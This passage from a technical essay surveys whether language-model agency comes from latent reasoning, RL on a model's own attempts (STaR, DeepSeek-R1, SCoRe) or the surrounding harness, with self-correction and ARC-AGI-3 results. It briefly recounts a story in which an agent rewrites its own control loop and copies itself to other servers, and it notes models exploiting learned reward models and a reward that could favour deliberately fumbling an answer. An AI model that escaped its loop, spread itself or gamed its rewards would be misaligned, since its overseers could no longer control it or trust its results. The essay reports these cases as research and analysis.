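That pattern is consistent with a search, but any model that is unsure of its next word spreads its probabilities. A greater difficulty is that the model still got 95.5 per cent on ProsQA in a control experiment with the same staged training but no continuous thoughts. Nearly all of the advantage over written reasoning therefore came from gradually removing the written steps, after which the model could evidently solve six-link problems in a single forward pass. Hao and colleagues themselves infer that computing capacity was probably not the limiting factor on this task.

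The thoughts did improve accuracy on arithmetic. Coconut solved 34.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems, about ten points more than the version with pause tokens, and its accuracy rose as the team increased the number of thoughts per written step from zero to one and then two. When they translated a first thought into words, it often corresponded to an intermediate quantity in the calculation. The written chain of thought still scored nearly nine points higher, but it used 25 tokens instead of 8. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes a trade-off behind such results, in which choosing a token commits the model to one path. This makes exact calculation possible but early mistakes more damaging.

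Coconut also depended on the written reasoning it was meant to replace. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model only on questions and answers, with continuous thoughts in between, it solved 14.4 per cent of the arithmetic problems, slightly fewer than a model that used no continuous thoughts.

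## The view that training a model to iterate over its own text makes it an agent

Coconut's training removed written steps from a model's reasoning. Supporters of the second view keep the text and change how the model learns to use it. They expect a model trained on enough of its own attempts to start planning, checking and correcting its work without software prompting it to.

### A prediction from 2023

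In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI put a language model inside a loop. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), a piece of fiction written at an AI safety camp, describes this design. A script works through an ordered series of prompts, which the story calls the core loop, and runs the tools that the model names in its replies. The developers in the story give an agent tools for editing its own core loop, and its test scores rise although the underlying model's weights stay the same. The agent later starts copying itself to other servers.

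One reader who commented on the story predicted that people would keep improving "recursive LLMs", systems in which a model hands parts of a task to copies of itself. They would do this through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and architecture search (trying out different designs), and would try to automate the search as soon as their networks seemed barely good enough to do it. The reader also warned that a system that routinely delegates might copy itself when it shouldn't, even with no drive to do so. The reader then partly withdrew the warning, because a model that has to wait for each copy's answer can't set off a runaway cascade, and there was no obvious profit in building one that doesn't wait.

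These predictions are about what developers would do, and they have held up well. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It put 340 in a category for models that train on data or rewards they generate themselves, and 393 in one for systems that improve while in use, for instance by rewriting their own harness. But the comment did not claim that training turns a model into an agent. In the systems of 2023, the surrounding program decided when to call the model again. The stronger claim is that fine-tuning can move this decision into the model's weights.

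### The argument in four premises

The best case for the stronger claim runs as follows.

1. An agent is a policy over sequences. At every step it assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, given everything that has happened so far. (This is a definition.)
2. A chain of thought is already a sequence of such choices, and it contains planning, checking and backtracking. (The first half follows from how models generate text. The second half is empirical.)
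3. Training that rewards only the final result changes the probability of every choice in the sequence, and so strengthens the choices that lead to good results. (The first half is mathematics. The second half is empirical.)
4. The result of a tool call is only more text in the sequence, so a policy trained on its own text can handle it in the same way. (The first half describes the format. The second half is empirical.)

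Therefore, training a model to reach correct results by iterating over its own text makes it an agent.

The framework is standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reasoning as a sequential decision process. But premise 1 defines an agent very broadly. A model that writes a sonnet also follows a policy over sequences, and few people would call it an agent for that reason. Chen and colleagues define an agent more narrowly, as a system that observes, acts and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Their definition excludes a bare model called once but includes the same model in a loop with tools and memory. A defender of the argument can reply that a minimal harness provides such a loop, and that the interesting question is how the weights behave inside it.

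Even then, the argument covers only part of the working definition of native agency. Writing a long solution to a maths problem gives a model practice in keeping to a goal, recovering from mistakes and deciding when to stop, but hardly any in choosing tools or managing a memory larger than the context window.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from format to behaviour in premise 4. In a chain of thought, the model has written every token after the prompt, so the text rarely contains anything to which it would have assigned a very low probability. An agent that opens a web page can get text the model would have been very unlikely to write, or the page can fail to load.

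### STaR: training on reasoning that worked

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied an early version of the training, the Self-Taught Reasoner, to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They wanted the model to write out a rationale before each answer, but had only a handful of worked examples. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Show the model about ten examples with rationales, then have it write a rationale and an answer for every question in a large set.
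2. Keep the rationales that ended in the correct answer and throw away the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and have it write a rationale that leads there. If it now reaches that answer, store the rationale without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the improved model until its accuracy stops rising.

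The third step, called rationalisation, makes up for a weakness in the method. A model that learns only from its successes learns nothing from the questions it fails, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones.

GPT-J trained with STaR scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When fine-tuned to give answers directly, GPT-J scored about 60 per cent and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0 per cent. In adding numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds of STaR, compared with 76.3 per cent for a version trained without rationales. Before training, it scored less than 1 per cent on two-digit sums, even with worked examples in the prompt.

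Zelikman and colleagues also relate their filter to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. If *r̂* is a sampled rationale, *ŷ* the answer that follows it, *y* the correct answer and *x* the question, then the direction in which the weights should move to raise the expected number of correct answers is

∇*J* = Σ E[ 1(*ŷ* = *y*) ∇ log *p*(*ŷ*, *r̂* | *x*) ],

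where the sum runs over the questions and 1(*ŷ* = *y*) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying by zero has the same effect as discarding the attempt, so STaR approximates this rule by fine-tuning on the attempts that remain. The filter is crude, however. CommonsenseQA offers five choices per question, so a guess passes one time in five whatever rationale comes before it.

Most of the iteration in STaR happens between rounds of training, and the researchers' script controls it. The finished model writes one rationale and one answer, and the method does not train it to check its first attempt and make a second.

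### DeepSeek-R1: rewarding whole attempts

That behaviour drew attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), its work on outcome-based reinforcement learning. This method rewards an attempt based only on whether its result is correct. DeepSeek applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text but had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, is now mainly of historical interest, but later work still uses the same basic method.

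Each training step used 32 questions from mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, sampling tokens at random so that the attempts differed. DeepSeek then scored the attempts with simple rules. An attempt earned one reward if its final answer matched the known solution or its program passed the tests, and another if it put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score attempts because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such networks during long training.

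The next step turns the rewards into a comparison within the group. If *r*₁ to *r*_G are the rewards for the *G* attempts at one question, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If all eight attempts also earn the format reward, the mean rises by the same amount as every reward and the advantages don't change.

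If only one of the eight attempts were right, its advantage would be 2.65, so rare successes have a larger effect. If all eight are wrong, or all eight right, no attempt differs from the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. Unlike in STaR, wrong attempts therefore contribute to learning, but only when the model sometimes succeeds at the same question. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly reports, from experiments with a range of base models, that training fails when the problems are too hard for the base model to solve by exploring.

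The update then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Two safeguards keep it from going too far. One caps the effect of any single update, and the other penalises the model for drifting away from a recent copy of itself. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and before the safeguards take effect attempt *i* moves the weights in the direction

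*A*ᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the question, *o*ₜ is the token at position *t* and π_θ is the model's policy. All tokens in an attempt share one advantage. This proves the mathematical half of premise 3, but it also shows how little the reward reveals about individual steps. A pointless detour in a right attempt gets the same 1.73 as the decisive idea, and a sound step in a wrong attempt gets −0.58. Only over many attempts does a useful step stand out, by turning up more often in successes than in failures. A step that makes no difference to the answer may survive indefinitely. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes from its experiments that a reward for the answer is not enough to make the written reasoning matter to that answer.

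Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, although the reward did not favour length. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model began to check its results, reconsider earlier steps and explore alternative approaches within a single answer. Its reinforcement learning included no demonstrations of these habits, though the prompt told it to reason before answering. In one example, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote "wait" three times, noted an "aha moment" and started again with the same first step, squaring both sides.

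DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence than R1-Zero that a model can develop behaviour it was never shown, since DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. The company did so because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

### Whether reflection was already there

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 maths questions and found that it already wrote "aha", "wait" and remarks about verifying the problem. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers with such reflections were not necessarily more accurate. So reinforcement learning had made an existing behaviour more frequent.

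*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word remained almost absent in 17 of the 18. One model with 32 billion parameters improved from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent, although its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on written reasoning from elsewhere picked up the word. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of training, "wait" appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the initial training on general text, and 4.03 times after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate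 from about 5 to about 13.

The count shows where the word comes from, but not necessarily where the behaviour comes from, because a model can check its work without writing that it is doing so. Still, Kou and colleagues also counted similar phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", and found that none had replaced the word. Large gains in mathematics evidently don't require the visible signs of reflection that made R1-Zero famous.

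The visible signs also don't produce the gains. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) forced a base model to write "Wait" whenever it began a new heading straight after a formula. Its accuracy on 120 AIME problems fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent.

This supports premise 2 only in part. Planning and checking do occur in chains of thought, but they owe much to the written reasoning of people and other models in the training data. Experiments on base models already trained on such material can't show that iteration created the behaviour. The same caution applies to *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a base model with a trillion parameters, when trained by reinforcement learning, spontaneously began to verify its own work and to pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel.

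### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about whether a model that succeeds more often after training has gained an ability or only uses an old one more consistently. They try to distinguish the two with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model gets a problem right 2 per cent of the time, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4 per cent. A high value of *k* therefore reveals abilities that an ordinary test would miss.

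Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to models for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

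To check whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They have weaker evidence for their claim that the trained model's solutions were already probable under the base model, because that comparison used only two problems. They also found that fine-tuning a model on the reasoning of a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve, which fits the evidence about where "wait" comes from.

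Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. To analyse the result, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text except where the two models preferred different next tokens. At those positions, about 4 per cent of the total, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. The table shows the percentage of the 120 AIME problems solved at least once.

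| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the hybrid, which borrows only a few tokens from the trained model, has nearly all of the gain at one attempt and does better than the trained model at 256, though its lead over the base model there could still be chance. In the main run, borrowed tokens recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Opening with the trained model's usual first word, "Alright", recovered 35 per cent alone, while a method that only made the base model's most probable solutions more likely recovered nothing on these problems. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, not signs of reflection. Training had evidently changed a small number of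 decisions, each of which could redirect everything the base model wrote afterwards. That looks like an improved policy, which the argument for agency requires. Zhang and colleagues add that their results don't show that training created any line of reasoning the base model could not have produced.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving steps a model can already perform, which lets it combine them into long solutions it could not produce before. Suppose, for example, that training raises the chance of getting a single step right from 80 to 98 per cent, and one wrong step ruins the task. For a task of ten steps, the chance of success rises from 11 to 82 per cent. The base model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 would register no new ability. For a task of 40 steps, the chance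 rises from about 1 in 7,500 to 45 per cent. The base model would have only a 3 per cent chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts, so the same training would count as having created an ability. Whether the gain counts as reliability or a new ability therefore depends partly on the length of the task.

Tang and colleagues propose that both processes occur, first a "discovery" phase in which the range of problems the model can solve grows, then a longer phase of "sharpening" within that range. But they say that discovery unlocks dormant pathways, and their method starts by amplifying reasoning that is very improbable under the base model. On this account, the early phase also draws on what the base model contains.

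More reliable steps would be a large gain for an agent even if nothing else changed, because an agent that sends an email or deletes a file can't make 256 attempts and keep the best. The findings of Yue and colleagues are therefore compatible with the view that such training produces agents. They count against the idea that it can do so from any base model, because if the model never recovers from a certain kind of failure, there is no recovery for the training to reward.

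Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment over several turns might overcome the limit. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small set of paragraphs up to five times per question. The hardest questions required a second search that depended on the result of the first, as in finding the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A version fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved 73.

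The reinforcement-learned model solved five questions that the original model could not, and failed on one that the original solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time, so this is slight evidence of a new ability. The evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation is stronger, because the reinforcement-learned model solved nine questions that the imitating model could not, and failed on only one that the imitating model solved. Zhai and colleagues trace the improvement mainly to how the model used the text it retrieved, not to what it searched for, which would fit the premise that a tool result is only more text. But this model had trained with the search tool, so the experiment can't show whether training on its own reasoning would have been enough. It tested transfer only in the opposite direction,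 from search to mathematics without tools, and the model solved 84 of 100 problems both before and after training.

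## The view that agency comes from the loop around the model

Of the three loops, only the agent loop brings in new information. This is central for researchers who locate agency outside the weights. They think an agent makes progress because tests, tools and people correct it, and that iteration without this correction soon stops helping.

Information theory gives the claim an exact form. Let *F* be the facts that determine whether an answer is right, *K* everything the model has at the start (the prompt and the weights), and *A*₁, *A*₂, … its successive answers. If nothing comes in from outside, *F* can affect the answers only through *K*, so for every *n*

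*I*(*A*ₙ; *F*) ≤ *I*(*K*; *F*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example of the linked web pages, *K* contains nothing about where page C leads, so the right-hand side is zero and ten revisions are as useless as one. But the limit is set by *K*, and a first answer may fall well short of it. In a long sum, the prompt fixes the answer completely, and a second look can help if the model is able to find its own mistake. Whether models can do this is an empirical question.

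A critique from a second model call doesn't change the inequality. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) does not count the critique as external evidence because the second call works from nearly the same record as the first. The paper does accept a failed test as external evidence, although the test may expose a symptom without its cause. Chen and colleagues rank the possible signals by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and observe that systems improve more when the signal is stronger.

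The argument so far supports giving a model an environment, which even a minimal harness does. The claim that software should also determine what to check, what to keep and when to stop requires evidence that models do these things badly on their own.

### Revising without feedback

By 2023, several groups had reported that models gave better answers after reviewing their first attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* with three prompts. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then used the review to answer again. It could review and answer again up to two times. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, which the model had to recall from memory in this test.

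The team ran this procedure under two conditions. In one, as in some earlier work, the software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop when they matched. In the other, the model got no such signal and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Correct answer ends the loop | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
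|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

If the loop stops as soon as the model gives the correct answer, the score can't fall, because the model never revises a right answer. GPT-3.5 first got 24.2 per cent of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong. Guessing up to twice among the four remaining options, without repeating a guess, would correct half of those answers on average and raise the score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent, so guessing by elimination could account for most of its gain.

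Without the signal, accuracy fell or stayed the same. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and all three lowered both models' accuracy.

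They found other reasons for the earlier successes. When copies of a model criticised one another's answers to GSM8K, accuracy was 83.0 per cent with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2. In a writing task, the original prompt hadn't made clear that the text had to include every concept on a list. Once the team added this instruction, the first draft covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts, and revision lowered the figure to 75.1.

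### Training a model to revise

None of these models had been trained specifically to revise their answers, so one could reply that such training would help. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Recursive Introspection* with a method called RISE. The model attempts a problem several times, receiving a fixed prompt to correct its last answer before each new attempt. The software then adds an improved answer, which either comes from a stronger model or is the best of several further samples from the same model. Fine-tuning gives more weight to answers with higher rewards, and the procedure repeats with the updated model.

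After two rounds of this training, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters solved 37.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt and 55.0 per cent by majority vote over five successive attempts. A majority vote over five independent first attempts solved 51.0 per cent, so about four points of the gain came from making the attempts in sequence and the rest from having five answers to choose from. This model had also learned from a stronger one. When a Llama 3 model learned only from its own samples, five successive attempts solved 73.8 per cent and five independent ones solved 80.7 per cent.

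In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to teach a model to correct itself using only its own output. They first showed why simpler methods fail. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to the MATH competition problems, its accuracy dropped from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections, as in STaR, gave 55.4 per cent on the first attempt and 41.2 on the second. One problem is that fixed examples contain the mistakes of an earlier version of the model, which differ from those it makes after training. Another is that the model may learn to give the best first answer it can and then leave it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts led to the same behaviour, because on the training problems repeating a right answer receives the same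 reward as correcting a wrong one.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would write. The model can therefore raise its reward only by getting better at the second attempt. In the second stage both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus,

*b* = α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

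where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for repairing a wrong answer, 1 for preserving a right one and −2 for spoiling it. Over both attempts, a repair is then worth 3 and two right answers only 2, so the model could in principle profit from fumbling its first attempt. There is little sign that it did. First-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0 per cent on MATH, and on the HumanEval programming test it slipped from 53.7 to 52.4.

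On MATH, the trained model's score rose from 60.0 per cent on the first attempt to 64.4 on the second. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between this rise of 4.4 and the untrained model's fall of 11.2. Training mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone, as it cut the share of MATH problems where revision made a right answer wrong from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent, but raised the share where revision corrected a wrong answer only from 4.6 to 5.8. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, where the team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, the trained model's score rose from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent between attempts, without the model seeing any test results. In programming, training nearly doubled the share of problems corrected, from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent.

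Both parts of the method contributed to the gain on MATH, which fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. A version trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts did better on the first answer (61.8 per cent), but revision lowered its score to 59.4. This is some evidence against the argument that rewarding correct results teaches a model to correct itself, although a model that handles a separate request for revision badly may still check its work within one long answer.

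SCoRe shows that models can learn to revise their answers without feedback, but training still depended on an outside check because an answer key supplied every reward. Kumar and colleagues also trained only one round of correction, while a long task takes hundreds of steps.

### Revision in newer models

Revision seems to work best when the model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five recent models on problems that include SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's score on SAT from 78.6 to 92.7 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 per cent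 of the SAT problems, compared with up to 13.3 per cent on other reasoning tests. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2 to 35.4 per cent, which could be chance.

The SAT result suggests that progress does not always require outside feedback, since the formula is in the prompt and the model can check its own answers against it. But Huang and colleagues had recommended comparing revision with a majority vote over an equal number of answers. Stav and colleagues did not do this, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation.

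Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, examined 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 tested on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − *a*) × recovery − *a* × harm,

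where recovery is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and harm is the share of right answers that it spoils. Llama-3.1-8B had a recovery rate of 35.0 per cent and a harm rate of 19.1 per cent on GSM8K. It gained 25.5 points, because only 17.4 per cent of its first answers were right. With the same two rates, a model that started at 95 per cent would lose about 16 points. Good models have more to lose, and their remaining mistakes may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

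Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained for long reasoning, answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly before revision and 1,216 after it, fixing 27 errors and making 31 new ones. A token limit had cut off about half of its reasoning, so this is weak evidence about what it could do with a higher limit. Such limits can also create false gains. *The Calibration Floor*, a 2026 study of self-correction, found that a large model called Hy3 scored 27.5 points higher after revision on a sample of MMLU questions. Where both of its answers were in a readable format, revision had changed none of them. The second pass had apparently supplied answers missing from the first.

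The experiment that forced a base model to write "Wait" showed that longer reasoning within one answer carries a similar risk. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), prompting a chemistry model to reason longer made it backtrack more often but did not improve its accuracy. Zhang found that firmer instructions to switch answers on BoolQ increased spoiled answers more than repaired ones.

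Outside feedback can also do damage if a model accepts it uncritically. When the chemistry model was told it was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its right answers and corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong ones. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) put 327 questions to two models and challenged each first answer repeatedly, mostly with challenges from other models. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3 per cent of the time when it had been right and the challenger wrong, and 84.1 per cent of the time when it had been wrong and the challenger right. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25.1 and 93.2 per cent. Both patterns look more like a tendency to give way than an ability to tell good arguments from bad.

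Neither reinforcement learning for accuracy nor SCoRe fixed this. Abbasloo and Cheng then had each model argue against its own answer, judge whether the objection was right, and answer again, with rewards for right answers and a right judgment. Against eleven strong challengers, the resulting models gave up right answers less often than conventionally trained versions, by 25.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 for Gemma-2 9B. So the ability to use outside feedback well depends partly on a model's weights, and training on the model's own text can improve it.

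### Errors over a long task

As calculated earlier, if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a run of a hundred steps is free of errors about 37 per cent of the time. Repair changes this considerably. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and *c* the share of errors that something catches and repairs, the chance that no error survives *n* steps is

*P* = (1 − ε(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 100, this is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. The longest task with an even chance of success grows from 69 steps to 346.

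In the formula, repair raises the success rate regardless of where it comes from. Either a test suite or a model trained to notice errors could catch four in five. Training that raised the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.8 per cent would give the same 82 per cent without any repair.

Accounting for false alarms strengthens the case for an outside check. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors but also spoils 1 per cent of correct steps. The total error rate per step is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1.2 per cent, and the chance of a clean run falls to 30 per cent, which is worse than with no reviewer. The reviewer helps only if it spoils fewer than about 0.8 per cent of correct steps. Among the six cases Zhang details, the lowest harm rate was 1.4 per cent. The comparison is only rough, because those were test questions and most steps in a long task are easier. But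 a compiler or a well-written test rarely rejects correct work, which matters as much as catching mistakes when steps are already reliable.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they are not. If failures cluster in certain tasks, the formula is too pessimistic. For example, if half of all tasks have no errors and the other half fail at 2 per cent of their steps, the average is still 1 per cent, but 57 per cent of runs succeed instead of 37. For repair, assuming independence is too optimistic. A model that has misunderstood its task may review every step with the same misunderstanding, so its chance of catching the resulting errors could be close to zero. A check that someone else wrote from the specification is less likely to contain the same mistake. The arithmetic therefore supports the outside loop to the extent that its checks fail for different reasons than the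 model does.

### Why the agent programs of 2023 stalled

AutoGPT got outside feedback by searching the web, reading and writing files, and running programs. Users still reported that it repeated searches, drifted from the task, or kept running until they stopped it. These reports are anecdotal, and the causes of these failures are partly inferred.

Unreliable steps were probably one cause, since many would have succeeded less often than the 99 per cent assumed in the calculation above. AutoGPT also prompted the model to criticise its own plan at each step, which is close to the procedure that lowered GPT-4's accuracy in the tests by Huang and colleagues. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, so the model soon lost access to earlier results, which would explain some of the repetition.

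Feedback did not always help the models of that time. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong models failed to repair their programs even with test cases in the prompt. Huang and colleagues cite another from that year in which seeing the results of running a program helped considerably. An outer loop with tools was evidently not enough to make those models dependable agents. This counts against the simplest version of the third view, in which the surrounding software supplies whatever the model lacks.

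### One model in two harnesses

A test from September 2026 shows how far the result can depend on both. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, not only on how many games it solves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The table shows Astra's percentage scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

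| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The games and their responses are the same in both, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from how much of its earlier work the model can still use, not from more outside feedback.

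OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move. On the public games, it scored 13.3 per cent with that harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries.

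Those who locate agency in the surrounding software can cite a clean comparison in which the weights stayed the same and the score rose by 37 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard one by 34 points, and concludes that the higher score belongs to an assembled system. Other models show the same effect. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize's leaderboard lists at 30.16 per cent.

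People who credit agency to training can cite the same tables. With the Standard harness, changing only the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter harness contains no strategy for the games, and mostly returns to Astra what it has already worked out. OpenAI adds that its models keep their reasoning during training, so a harness that discards it removes something they have learned to rely on.

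The two scores measure different parts of native agency. The working definition includes managing memory, which the Standard harness tests by making the model depend on its own notes. Astra's result on that harness was good but far from perfect. With the Provider Adapter harness, software manages part of the memory, so the score shows how well the weights handle exploration, planning and recovery when memory is no longer the obstacle. Both scores provide little evidence about open-ended work because the games have fixed rules and goals, as ARC Prize notes.

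In the Standard column, the score also fell from 35.2 per cent with no reasoning to 17.5 per cent with low reasoning effort. ARC Prize does not explain the drop. Without private reasoning, Astra may have put more of its thinking into notes that survived to the next move, while at low effort it may have reasoned privately and then lost the result. There was no such drop with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the private reasoning.

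### Loops that restart the model

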